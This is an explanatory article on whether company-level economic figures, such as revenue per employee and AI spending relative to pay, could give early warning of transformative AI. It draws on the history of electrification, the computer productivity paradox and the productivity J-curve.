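# Firm-level economic indicators as early warnings of transformative AI

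## What firm-level indicators are and how they could give early warning

Firm-level economic indicators are figures about individual companies, such as sales, number of employees, and spending on software and computing. Managers and investors have long used them to judge how well a business is doing. A newer idea is to watch them for signs that artificial intelligence (AI) is starting to change the whole economy, in the hope that those signs will show up there before they appear in national statistics or tests of AI models.

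*The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft research agenda by the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, over a much shorter time. The definition comes from Holden Karnofsky of the foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns outcomes, so a model that passed every exam but left the economy unchanged would not qualify.

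Proposed numerical thresholds differ a good deal. The draft mentions output growth of 30% a year, roughly ten times the average of the industrial age. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% it doubles in under three. The later version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), sets a lower threshold, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises as growth in total factor productivity of at least three to five times the historical average. If that average were 1% a year, 3% would be enough. The same company figures could therefore be a correct warning under one definition and a false alarm under the other.

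### The basic measures

A hypothetical translation agency has 50 employees and $10 million in yearly sales, and it spends $4 million a year on rent, software and freelance work. Its revenue per employee is $200,000, which is yearly sales divided by the number of people on the payroll. Its value added is $6 million, which is revenue minus the goods and services it buys from other firms. Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. With output measured as value added, the agency's labour productivity is $120,000 per worker.

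Now suppose the agency dismisses half its staff and rents AI systems for $3 million a year, while sales hold steady. Revenue per employee, the most accessible of these figures, doubles to $400,000. Value added drops to $3 million because the rented AI is a purchase from another firm, so labour productivity, the more careful measure, stays at $120,000.

Total factor productivity takes more data. Its growth is the part of output growth that measured labour and capital do not explain:

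TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share of income × growth in labour) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

If output grows by 5%, hours worked by 2% and capital by 3%, and labour earns two thirds of income, the inputs explain about 2.3 percentage points of the growth and the remaining 2.7 are TFP growth. A single company's inputs are hard to measure from outside, so *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), a study of large listed US companies, uses revenue per employee as a workable substitute for TFP.

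A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. A coding benchmark, for example, gives a model reports of software bugs and checks whether its repairs work. A leading indicator is a figure that usually moves before the thing it is used to predict, as building permits move before house construction. A false alarm is a signal that wrongly suggests a transformation is coming. In the late 1990s, for example, digital technology nearly doubled US productivity growth, to 2.5%, according to an opinion piece in the Gulf Times. The gain was real, but it would have been a mistake to read it as the start of a second Industrial Revolution.

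### Four candidate figures

Revenue per employee is the easiest indicator to obtain. If AI were replacing labour on a large scale, this ratio would climb steeply in many industries at once, because sales would hold up while payrolls shrank. A jump at a few software companies would be much weaker evidence, since software firms have always been able to sell more copies without hiring in proportion.

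The share of research done by AI matters most at the companies that build AI, where better models could speed up work on the next ones. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) regard AI's acceleration of AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They suggest that once AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research, planners who had assumed a long wait should revise that assumption. If AI were replacing researchers on a large scale, its share of the research would pass this mark and results would also arrive faster. Both signs are needed because, according to the report, rising automation may be necessary just to keep progress at its current pace.

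A less familiar indicator is how quickly companies enter new markets. A company entering an unfamiliar trade usually has to recruit people who know it, train them and build a department. If companies could rent that labour as software, the time between deciding to enter a market and making the first sale would probably fall sharply, and small companies would probably appear in fields where they had no experienced staff.

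Another indicator is a firm's spending on AI relative to pay. *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from the AI developer Google DeepMind, recommends tracking this ratio over time (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026). If the translation agency's 25 remaining employees earn $80,000 each, it now spends $1.50 on AI for every dollar of pay. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, ratios like that would appear in ordinary businesses well outside the technology sector.

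In the paper's model, however, human employment changes gradually when AI displaces workers inside existing firms, but it can change suddenly when firms made up of AI outcompete firms made up of people. In the second case, the ratio at the older firms might look unremarkable until they lose their customers. Imas and colleagues therefore also want data on the whole population of firms, to see whether AI-only companies are taking over markets.

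### The research agenda's list

The 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues contains a broad list of things to watch, in seven groups. Few of the entries concern companies.

| Group | Examples | Figures about companies |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to AI | computing power, energy, raw materials, labour | staff and pay at AI developers, if broken out by company |
| Technology | benchmark scores, robot dexterity, how easily machines substitute for labour | none |
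| Production and output | productivity, GDP growth, wages, employment | productivity of individual firms |
| Financial markets | share prices, energy prices, interest rates | share prices and AI revenue of technology companies |
| Industry structure | new industries, market concentration | company formations and bankruptcies |
| Income distribution | labour's share of income, inequality | none |
| International | terms of trade, gaps in income between countries | none |

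The list has nineteen entries in seven groups, and at most four use company figures. The entries on formations and bankruptcies count firms but don't measure what happens inside them. The list omits speed of entry and AI spending relative to pay. The closest it comes to covering research automation is a footnote about a 2023 study by Besiroglu and colleagues, which found that capital's share of spending in AI research was rising.

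The draft looks beyond benchmarks because their scores do not translate into economic effects in any obvious way. It proposes a public dashboard of economic indicators, starting from the work of the economist William Nordhaus. He looked for evidence that computing was replacing labour well enough to set off explosive growth and largely did not find it, but he used figures for the whole economy. The 2025 version of the agenda still lists the detection of an AI-driven growth explosion among its open questions.

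### The usual order

Most people who follow AI assume that progress shows up in benchmarks before it shows up in business figures. A model must be able to do a task before a company can use it for that task, and the company must then buy the model, reorganise work around it and report the results. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton et al., 2026) observes that benchmark results are sometimes taken for leading indicators of automation. According to the RAND report, regulatory approval, liability, reorganisation, infrastructure and public resistance can all slow the later steps. Companies also spend early on training and new working methods, and the costs of this intangible capital show up before the returns. National statistics come later still, and the Gulf Times piece describes GDP growth as a lagging indicator at best.

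Company figures have mostly fitted this order so far. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* found that, between 2016 and 2025, firms that had adopted AI more deeply did not consistently earn more revenue per employee. The study does not establish why, but the gains may not have arrived yet, or firms whose staff were already less productive may have been keener to adopt AI.

There are nevertheless three ways in which the order could reverse.

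### Models that developers have not released

Outside testers mostly score models that the public can use. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, for example, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluate public models for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. A developer can use a stronger model for its own research months before anyone outside can test it. Sarma and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a feedback loop inside a laboratory compresses years of progress into months or weeks, before the wider economy is much affected. The earliest signs would then be in the company's own records, such as logs of code changes and internal productivity measures.

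Internal company records may well give earlier warning than benchmarks, but for now mainly to insiders. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to a leading developer, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

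### Benchmarks that run out of room

Once the best models approach a benchmark's top score, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, and some lose their value sooner because the questions leak into training data. A company's sales and payroll have no such limit. If models kept improving after benchmarks saturated, business figures could be the first to reflect it.

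METR's own work shows the problem. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original figure mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR has to keep building longer ones as models improve. In November, Kinniment and colleagues warned in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

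Longer tasks are expensive to build, and many lack an answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the more open-ended tests in the November update. Models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people. Models therefore still have room to improve on work that calls for judgement. However, experts have to score this work, so these tests are slower to run than the ones they supplement.

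### Work inside an organisation

The last route concerns what benchmarks test. Barres and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who must work out when a group of staff officially started their jobs after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the information is scattered across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, and some of it is contradictory and some confidential. A typical benchmark removes the hard part by supplying the facts and the authority to act. Of the 522 prominent benchmarks the researchers examined, only 118 (23%) claimed to cover any such organisational condition.

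Imas and colleagues show with a small model why this gap could hide a turning point. They separate competence at tasks from coordination, meaning how well workers, human or AI, build on each other's output. In their worked example, output per worker peaks when a firm has

m* = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

workers, where c is the average coordination score. At c = 0.75, the value they give human specialists, the best size is six. Raising c from 0.50 to 0.55 takes the best size from 2.5 workers to about 2.9. The same step from 0.94 to 0.99 takes it from about 28 to 174, and above 1 the peak disappears, so that a larger firm always produces more per worker. Near the threshold, an improvement too slight for any benchmark to pick up could reorganise an industry, and the change would show first in the size and make-up of firms.

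This is theory, and the authors call their choice of formula somewhat ad hoc. The evidence they cite also suggests that AI teams are some way below the threshold. Estimates of how output grows with the number of AI agents on a team put the exponent between 0.48 and 0.68, and the threshold is 1. The authors add that these estimates probably understate the value of such teams because they ignore the time saved.

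Organisational difficulty can also have the opposite effect. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If that comparison is roughly right, company records would have corrected a premature alarm based on benchmarks, which is useful but different from giving the first warning.

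### What an early warning needs

An indicator that moves first is useful as a warning only if it leaves governments or companies enough time to act. Sarma and colleagues think yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrived in the late 2020s. Headcounts that companies publish once a year have the same weakness.

An early-warning indicator must also produce few misses, cases where the transformation comes but the indicator gives no warning. Revenue per employee would miss a developer whose AI was doing most of the company's research but had not yet produced anything to sell.

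An indicator must also produce few false alarms. Had the translation agency replaced its 25 employees with a $3 million contract with another agency, its revenue per employee would still have doubled, with no AI involved. When an event is rare, even a modest error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a transformation has a 5% chance of starting in any given year, and an indicator catches nine out of ten real starts but also goes off in one ordinary year out of ten. In 1,000 such years it would give 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be false. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real starts and give later warning. Nobody can yet measure these error rates for transformative AI because it has no past cases. The nearest substitutes are earlier technologies that remade the economy.

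## What happened with electricity and computers

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been buying computers for three decades, yet national productivity growth had slumped, a mismatch economists came to call the productivity paradox. This period is a good test of firm-level indicators because several researchers studied individual companies' accounts from the same years. If such indicators give early warning, the gains from computers should have appeared in those accounts before the national figures.

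US total factor productivity (TFP) growth fell from about 1.45% a year between 1929 and 1966 to 0.04% between 1966 and 1989, according to David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. Official figures released in May 1998 still showed output per hour growing by only 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996, half a percentage point slower than in the previous sixteen years.

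### Electric factories

In *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), the Stanford economic historian Paul David saw the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current, as a precedent for the computer. Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. At the end of that decade, electric motors supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share reached about 5% in 1899, 11% in 1904, just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

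Productivity took much longer to respond. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) finds that manufacturing TFP grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

The delay had to do with the layout of factories. In a steam-powered mill, one engine turned a system of overhead shafts, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. Machines had to stand where the shafts ran, and the walls had to be strong enough to hold the shafts up. Many owners who electrified early kept this layout and installed a motor to turn each section of shaft, which engineers called group drive. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites an estimate that energy made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so any saving on fuel was minor.

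The larger savings came with unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Owners could then remove the shafts, put up light single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Moving materials had accounted for more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill, so a straight path through the plant saved a lot of labour.

Few owners would scrap a working steam plant to switch to electric power. Power from utilities also became much cheaper only after about 1914, and new factories were easier to finance in the 1920s. David calculated that growth in the capacity of electric motors accounts, statistically, for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing TFP in that decade. David and Wright also give considerable weight to the end of mass immigration from Europe. Relative to prices, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier,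 so employers had a strong reason to reorganise work regardless of electrification.

It is hard to say whether factory records would have given earlier warning, because the original returns of the US manufacturing census for those years no longer exist. Damron instead used reports that North Carolina's labour department published at the time. They cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, when the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Damron compared the change at mills that electrified with the change at mills that did not, and estimates that electrification raised output per worker by 10% and TFP by 9%. The electrified mills did not hire significantly more people, run more night shifts or make better cloth. Extra spindles per worker explain little of the gain, so most of it probably came from rearranging the work.

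In principle, a state official could have noticed the advantage of electric mills before the national surge began, because the reports gave the value of output from 1912, seven years earlier. But Damron's estimates pool all the years, so they do not show when the gains started, and the study was published a century after the surge.

The official would also have badly underestimated the coming rise in productivity. If every factory that switched gained 9%, moving from 50% to 80% electric power would have raised manufacturing TFP by roughly 2.7% over the 1920s. The actual rise was 76%. Much of the difference comes from causes other than electricity. But a before-and-after comparison of existing mills also leaves out new factories designed around unit drive, and it misses anything that raised productivity at both electric and steam mills.

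### Computers in company accounts

The earliest company studies matched the disappointing national figures. According to a 2000 draft of Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Computing Productivity*, two teams examined a set of 60 business units from the early 1980s and found no evidence that computers added to output.

Results changed with data from the late 1980s. Frank Lichtenberg's *The Output Contributions of Computer Equipment and Personnel* (1993) studied firms across the business sector from 1988 to 1991 and found that computers contributed more to output than they cost. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt's *Paradox Lost?* (1996) reached a similar conclusion using more than 1,000 yearly observations on 367 large US firms from 1987 to 1991.

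Both studies estimated a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to what it uses. In its simplest form it is

Q = A × K^β₁ × L^β₂ × C^β₃

where Q is output, K ordinary capital, L labour and C computer capital, and A stands for productivity that the inputs do not explain. The exponent β₃ is the percentage by which output rises when computer capital rises by 1%. A regression finds the exponents that best fit the differences between firms. From β₃ one can work out what an extra dollar of computers brings in, which is β₃ × Q / C. In the 1996 paper it came to about 81 cents of output a year for each dollar of computer capital. Computers lose their value within a few years, so the return has to be high just to cover replacement, but this was more than enough.

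A companion working paper, *Computers and Growth*, studied 367 large firms from 1988 to 1992, with combined sales averaging nearly $2 trillion a year. It estimated that computers added about 1 percentage point a year to these firms' growth, more than all their other capital did.

An obvious objection is that well-run companies may simply buy more computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, addressed part of this by looking at growth instead of levels. Comparing each firm with its own past removes any constant difference in management quality between firms. They studied 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994 and measured growth over periods of different lengths.

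Over one year, an extra dollar spent on computers brought in about a dollar of output, which is a normal return. Over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times as large. For a firm with $1 billion of value added and yearly computer costs of $10 million, β₃ would be 0.01 with a normal return and 0.05 with a contribution five times as large. The 2000 draft, which covered 600 firms, had estimated the long-run contribution at two to five times the short-run contribution.

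Brynjolfsson and Hitt's explanation is that firms need several years to change their routines, retrain staff and redesign work around the machines. The productivity J-curve, explained in the next section, is a later formal version of this idea. AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*, a summary of Brynjolfsson and Hitt's 1998 article, gives some supporting evidence. Firms that combined computers with decentralised ways of working were about 5% more productive than firms that did neither, while firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off.

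The long-run figure is less reliable than the short-run one because eight years of data contain only one seven-year comparison per firm. Random errors in the records of firms' computer capital would also produce some of the same pattern, since they distort a one-year change much more than a seven-year change.

### How many years of warning

US productivity growth picked up around 1995. Output per hour in private business rose by roughly 1.5% a year in the first half of the 1990s and 2.5% a year from 1995 to 1998, and growth stayed high until about 2004. Lichtenberg's paper was circulating by November 1993, so firm-level evidence was available a little over a year before the acceleration began. *Paradox Lost?* came out about a year after the acceleration began.

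The lead is longer if measured to the date when economists recognised the acceleration. In January 2000, six years after Lichtenberg's paper and nearly four after *Paradox Lost?*, David still described most optimists in the profession as waiting to see whether the improvement would last. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Beyond Computation*, a survey from 2000, concludes that the link between computers and productivity emerged "well before" the surge in the national statistics. The record supports this, but most of the lead came from the slowness of the national figures. Somebody who needed to act before the acceleration itself would have had about fourteen months' warning.

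The early evidence showed that large firms were earning returns on computers between 1988 and 1991, but it gave no indication that national growth would rise by a percentage point in 1995 rather than in 1991 or 2005. The more informative result, that returns grow over time, came too late to help because it required comparing 1987 with 1994, which nobody could do until 1994 was over.

### Why the national figures lagged

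If computers were already adding a percentage point a year to large firms' growth around 1990, it is odd that national growth showed so little of the gain. Economists offered several explanations, with different implications for anyone watching company figures.

Part of the problem may have been mismeasurement. Statisticians can measure a steel mill's output more easily than a bank's, and service companies bought most of the computers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* reports dramatic gains in manufacturing but no clear evidence of gains in services. This difference would make sense if both sectors had similar gains and the statistics missed the ones in services.

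Mismeasurement affects company data less. The 2000 draft describes a wholesaler that brought in computerised stock control and raised its TFP by more than 9% a quarter. It held much less of each product, but its total stock hardly changed because it now carried many more products. National output figures can easily miss the value of wider choice, but the firm's sales will include it if customers will pay for it. Mismeasurement is unlikely to be the full explanation, though. Services were hard to measure before the slump too, and the acceleration did eventually appear in the official figures.

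A company's computers may also help it win customers from a rival, in which case its sales rise, the rival's fall and the country produces no more than before. The winner's accounts look the same as if its gain had added to national output, so company figures would raise a false alarm. If this redistribution were the main effect, returns should be smaller in studies of whole industries than in studies of firms. Industry studies did give mixed results, some finding zero or even negative returns.

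But there may be a technical reason for that. McGuckin and Stiroh (*Computers and Productivity*, 2000) ran similar estimates at several levels and found that combining different kinds of capital and different industries biases the results, especially for the whole economy. Redistribution also cannot account for the growth after 1995, since taking a rival's customers does not raise the total.

The economist Daniel Sichel had a simpler answer, which was that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter much. On his figures for 1987 to 1993, which David reports, hardware earned about 0.9% of national output and software 0.7%, and the amounts in use grew by about 17% and 15% a year. Their contribution to growth was therefore

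0.9 × 0.17 + 0.7 × 0.15 ≈ 0.26 percentage points a year.

David accepts that this may be right but points out that it doesn't explain the collapse in TFP growth. The argument still supports using firm-level indicators, because while a technology is a small part of the economy, its heavy users can show large gains that are not visible in the national average.

David favoured the explanation that gains lag behind adoption. Computers provided about 5% of the services that US businesses got from their equipment in 1985 and about 14% in 1990. By that measure, the economy of the late 1980s was about as computerised as factories were electrified at the start of the 20th century, twenty years before the gains from electricity arrived. The rising returns in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's data also fit this explanation.

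Lags and the small share together seem to explain the timing best. By the late 1990s companies owned far more computing equipment and had spent years reorganising around it. In breakdowns of the acceleration, the production and use of information technology account for about two thirds of it. The economist Robert Gordon argued, however, that the gains were mostly in the industries that made computers, with little sign of them in the industries that used computers.

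### The dot-com boom

In July 1996 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the US central bank, told Congress that the country was living through "one of those rare, perhaps once-in-a-century events". According to David, Greenspan saw the rise in corporate spending on office electronics and telecommunications since the late 1980s as part of a far-reaching transformation.

Over the next few years, technology companies' share prices and sales rose sharply. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology shares, roughly quintupled between mid-1995 and its peak in March 2000. Amazon's sales grew from $16 million in 1996 to $2.8 billion in 2000. In its 2000 financial year, Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic, increased its sales by more than half, to about $19 billion, and it was briefly the world's most valuable company.

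The Nasdaq then lost more than three quarters of its value by October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. The online shop Pets.com closed nine months after its shares began trading. Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory in 2001 and cut thousands of jobs. Amazon survived, but it lost $1.4 billion in 2000 and its shares fell by more than 90%. The telecommunications company WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and its reported profits turned out to be largely fraudulent.

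Most of the reported sales were real, but many depended on investors' money. Start-ups raised capital and used it to sell goods below cost, buy network equipment, and advertise with other start-ups. Cisco's sales and the number of online shops therefore rose for the same reason, although they looked like separate pieces of evidence, and both fell when the funding stopped. The estimates by Lichtenberg and by Brynjolfsson and Hitt were less exposed to this problem because they measured how much output firms got from their inputs.

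US productivity grew at least as fast in 2002 and 2003 as it had in the late 1990s, so the crash in share prices was also misleading as evidence that computers had been oversold.

Looking at how widely the gains had spread might have helped. David and Wright report that in the 1920s productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. They borrow the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between yeast-like growth, which rises everywhere at once, and mushroom-like growth, which comes up in scattered places. The most spectacular company figures of 1999 came mainly from internet firms, telecommunications and computer makers. But the 1920s result comes from comparing whole decades, which would be too slow for a warning system.

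### How much two cases can tell

Economists study electricity and computers because both eventually raised national productivity. Other technologies may well have given early adopters a clear advantage without ever doing much for national productivity. A fair test would have to include them, because it is impossible to estimate from successes alone how often gains at individual firms are a false alarm.

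Steam power, a possible third case, suggests that company figures can also mislead by attributing gains to a technology that came mostly from other causes. Factories with steam engines produced more per worker than others, but historians Damron cites argue that most of the advantage came from their larger size and finer division of labour.

The computer acceleration added about one percentage point a year to productivity growth for nine years, which left output per hour roughly 9% higher than it would otherwise have been. That is a much smaller economic change than the Industrial Revolution.

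David did not think his analogy made it possible to predict the path of computers from that of electricity. The weight of individual machine motors in factory power grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, and the weight of computers in business equipment grew by an estimated 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. He thought this match was more likely to be a coincidence than a sign of the same mechanism. In his view, the path of a new technology depends on business and policy decisions that people have yet to make. The same caution applies to predicting AI from either technology.

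The biggest uncertainty is probably how quickly AI's effects would appear. In both cases the delay came largely from the years that managers needed to rebuild factories or change office routines. AI may need just as much reorganisation, but it might also do some of the reorganising, and AI-only firms would have no old routines to replace. If the delay shrank from a decade to a year or two, changes would appear in company figures much less time before they appeared in national ones, and a method that compares firms over seven years would detect the transformation only after it had happened.

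## Why investment in know-how hides gains at first

When firms adopted electric motors and computers, they also retrained staff and reorganised work. This was a form of investment, because they gave up output at the time in return for more later. Economists call the lasting result intangible capital, meaning assets without physical form, such as software, data, trained staff and redesigned ways of working.

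Company accounts show little investment in know-how as an asset. Suppose a firm with a yearly profit of $2 million buys a $1 million machine that should last five years. Its accountants list the machine as an asset and deduct about $200,000 a year from profit. If the firm instead spends $1 million on teaching its staff to work with AI, the accountants deduct all of it in the first year and profit halves, even if the training stays useful for just as long.

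The usual defence of this rule is that firms make most intangible assets for themselves, so there is no sale price to check their value against, and that even choosing a unit for measuring knowledge is hard. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel reply in *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (2009) that firms also construct some of their own buildings, and that they buy many intangibles on the market, including patents and consultants' advice. They prefer a test from economic theory, which counts spending as investment if it "reduces current consumption in order to increase it in the future". US statisticians now apply this test to software and research in the national accounts, but not to training or reorganisation.

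### Adding up the spending

The most direct way to measure intangible capital is to add up what firms spend on it. Corrado and colleagues did this for US businesses, counting only spending whose effects last more than a year. They judged, for example, that about 60% of advertising spending qualified, and excluded the rest because some advertisements, such as those for this week's sale, have only short-term effects.

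| Kind of asset | Spending in 2000–03, $ billion a year | Assumed loss of value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computerised information, mainly software | 173 | 33% |
| Scientific research and development | 231 | 20% |
| Other development, such as new designs and films | 237 | 20% |
| Brands | 161 | 60% |
| Training and organisation | 425 | 40% |

The total was about $1.2 trillion a year, or 1.36 times what the same businesses spent on buildings and equipment, up from 0.54 times in the 1950s. Including the missing investment raises business output for 2000–03 by 12%.

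To turn yearly spending into a stock, the researchers used the equation

stock this year = new investment + (1 − rate of loss) × stock last year

A firm that spends $1 million a year on training and reorganisation ends up with a stock of know-how worth $2.5 million if that stock loses 40% of its value each year, or $5 million if it loses 20%. Corrado and colleagues acknowledge that economists know relatively little about the rate of loss.

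Training and organisation is the largest item and the most relevant to rebuilding a business around AI, but its data are among the weakest. The estimate combines old government surveys of training with the revenues of management consultants and trends in the number and cost of executives. It measures what firms spent, so a failed reorganisation adds as much to the total as a successful one that cost the same.

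### Inferring it from share prices

Investors may value know-how that accountants leave out. Tobin's q is a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. If q is well above 1, the company may own something valuable that is missing from its accounts.

Researchers can estimate how much market value goes with each kind of asset:

market value = λ₁ × ordinary assets + λ₂ × computers + …

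If markets worked without friction and the accounts were complete, every λ would be 1, because a dollar of assets would add a dollar to the firm's value. Brynjolfsson and Yang's *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments* used eight years of data on more than 1,000 US firms and found up to $10 of market value for each dollar of computers, but no such premium for other kinds of capital.

The best-known estimate comes from *Intangible Assets: Computers and Organizational Capital* (Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang, 2002). A 2018 draft of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson) puts it as high as $11.80 per dollar of computers, with a standard error of about $4, so the data are compatible with values from roughly $4 to $20.

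If λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 12, investors would value a firm with $100 million of ordinary assets and $5 million of computers at $160 million. Nobody would pay $60 million for computers that a rival can buy for $5 million, so on this view the other $55 million is the value of the skills, software and routines that the firm has built around them, which a rival would need years to build.

But high share prices can have other causes. Luohan Academy's *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms*, a summary of a talk by Brynjolfsson, reports that Neil Thompson of MIT asked why share prices should reflect the value of digital capital and not just supply and demand for shares. Shang-jin Wei of Columbia raised the effect of changes in market structure. A company with few competitors can also be worth far more than its assets. During the dot-com boom, this method would have found a lot of know-how in technology firms,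 and much of that estimate would have vanished in the crash even though the firms' routines stayed the same.

### Counting the people who build it

Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2020) tried to get around this problem in *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms* by separating the price of know-how from its quantity. They used LinkedIn data to track firms' investment in IT staff from 1990 to 2016, because the pay of these staff is much of the cost of building know-how around computers. They combined this data with a method from the economist Robert Hall. Market value is price times quantity, and firms add to a kind of capital faster when its price is high, so researchers can use these two relationships to solve for both price and quantity.

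Digital capital, meaning the assets that firms build around IT, made up at least 25% of the firms' assets by 2016. Its price had peaked around 2000, as one would expect from the dot-com boom. A small group of "superstar" firms owned a disproportionate share, so an average across all companies could easily hide a build-up at those firms.

A firm's digital capital predicted its productivity about three years ahead, which is the finding most relevant to early warning. Outsiders can also see job profiles long before a company reports better results. But LinkedIn only opened in 2003, so the figures for the 1990s depend on job histories that people entered later. As with the earlier computer studies, better-run firms may simply have hired more IT staff.

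An earlier paper by the same four economists, *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital* (2019), found that AI was associated with high market values before it was associated with higher revenue or productivity. Daniel Rock, one of the four, argued in slides for an OECD webinar that when firms own little AI capital and are adding to it quickly, its price should be high while its effect on productivity is still small. Older data technologies should have more normal prices and a stronger effect on productivity. The finding fits this prediction, but high share prices ahead of revenue are also typical of a bubble.

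### The productivity J-curve

Unmeasured investment distorts productivity figures first in one direction and then in the other. In the version of *The Productivity J-Curve* published in 2021, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson apply this idea to general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. The starting point is that

true output = measured output + unmeasured investment

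While employees are building know-how, the statistics include all of their hours but leave out the know-how they produce, so productivity looks too low. Later, when the know-how helps the firm make things it can sell, the statistics include the extra sales but leave out the know-how as an input, so productivity looks too high. A graph of the error over time dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J.

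The error in TFP growth from one kind of technology is

measured growth − true growth = s × m × (growth of the stock − growth of new investment)

where s is visible spending on the technology as a share of output, and m is the unmeasured investment that goes with each visible dollar. Suppose businesses spend 2% of output on AI software and each dollar comes with $3 of retraining and reorganisation. In the early years new investment grows by 25% a year and the stock by 10%. The error is 0.02 × 3 × (10 − 25), so measured growth is 0.9 percentage points too low. Some years later new investment grows by only 2% while the stock grows by 7%, and measured growth is 0.3 points too high.

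When the two growth rates are equal, the error is zero, however large the unmeasured investment is. For example, the 2018 draft found that each dollar of research and development was associated with about two to three dollars of market value, but the distortion was negligible because firms had been investing at a steady rate for decades.

The distortion was much larger for computers and software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, with the related intangibles included, US TFP was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed. The draft had put the gap at 22%, with a small contribution from research and development. The size of the revision shows how much the result depends on method. For the draft, they had no suitable company data on computers and software, so they assumed $10 of market value per dollar, a little below the 2002 estimate, and kept it constant for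 the whole period.

According to the draft, the two technologies had also reached different points on the curve. In 2016, software made measured TFP growth up to 0.86 percentage points too low, while hardware, where investment had slowed, made it about 0.2 points too high.

### A worked example

A firm makes $10 million of output a year. It then diverts a tenth of its effort to rebuilding its work around AI, and measured output drops to $9 million. When the rebuilding is finished, the same staff produce $12 million a year.

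| | Before | While rebuilding | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | $10 million | $9 million | $12 million |
| Unmeasured investment | 0 | $1 million | 0 |
| True output | $10 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| Change in measured output | | −10% | +33% |
| Change in true output | | 0% | +20% |

Measured growth in the last step is 33%, while true growth is 20%. Part of that 20% comes from the $1 million of know-how the firm has added, rather than from TFP growth. If the know-how loses 40% of its value each year and investors want a 10% return on top, it has to earn $500,000 a year, which accounts for 5 of the 20 percentage points.

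If the firm had 50 employees and its sales equaled its output, revenue per employee would fall from $200,000 to $180,000 and then rise to $240,000. An analyst looking for early signs of transformative AI would see a decline in the year when the firm was doing the most to change, and then an increase that overstated the firm's gains.

The same could happen with national figures. Suppose economists treat TFP growth of 3% a year as the threshold for a transformation. An error as large as the draft's 0.86 points for software would hide a transformation if it made true growth of 3.5% look like 2.6%, and would cause a false alarm if it made 2.5% look like nearly 3.4%.

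Comparing the firm's last year with the year before it started rebuilding gives the right answer, 20%. But this requires waiting until the rebuilding is over, and an outsider may not know when it began. Averaging over many firms does not solve the problem, because firms rebuild at different times. If half are rebuilding and half have finished, average measured output is $10.5 million, but average true output is $11 million.

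### Whether the evidence could refute it

A theory that predicts productivity will fall before it rises is convenient for anyone selling AI, because they can cite a rise as evidence that the technology works and attribute a fall to unseen investment in know-how.

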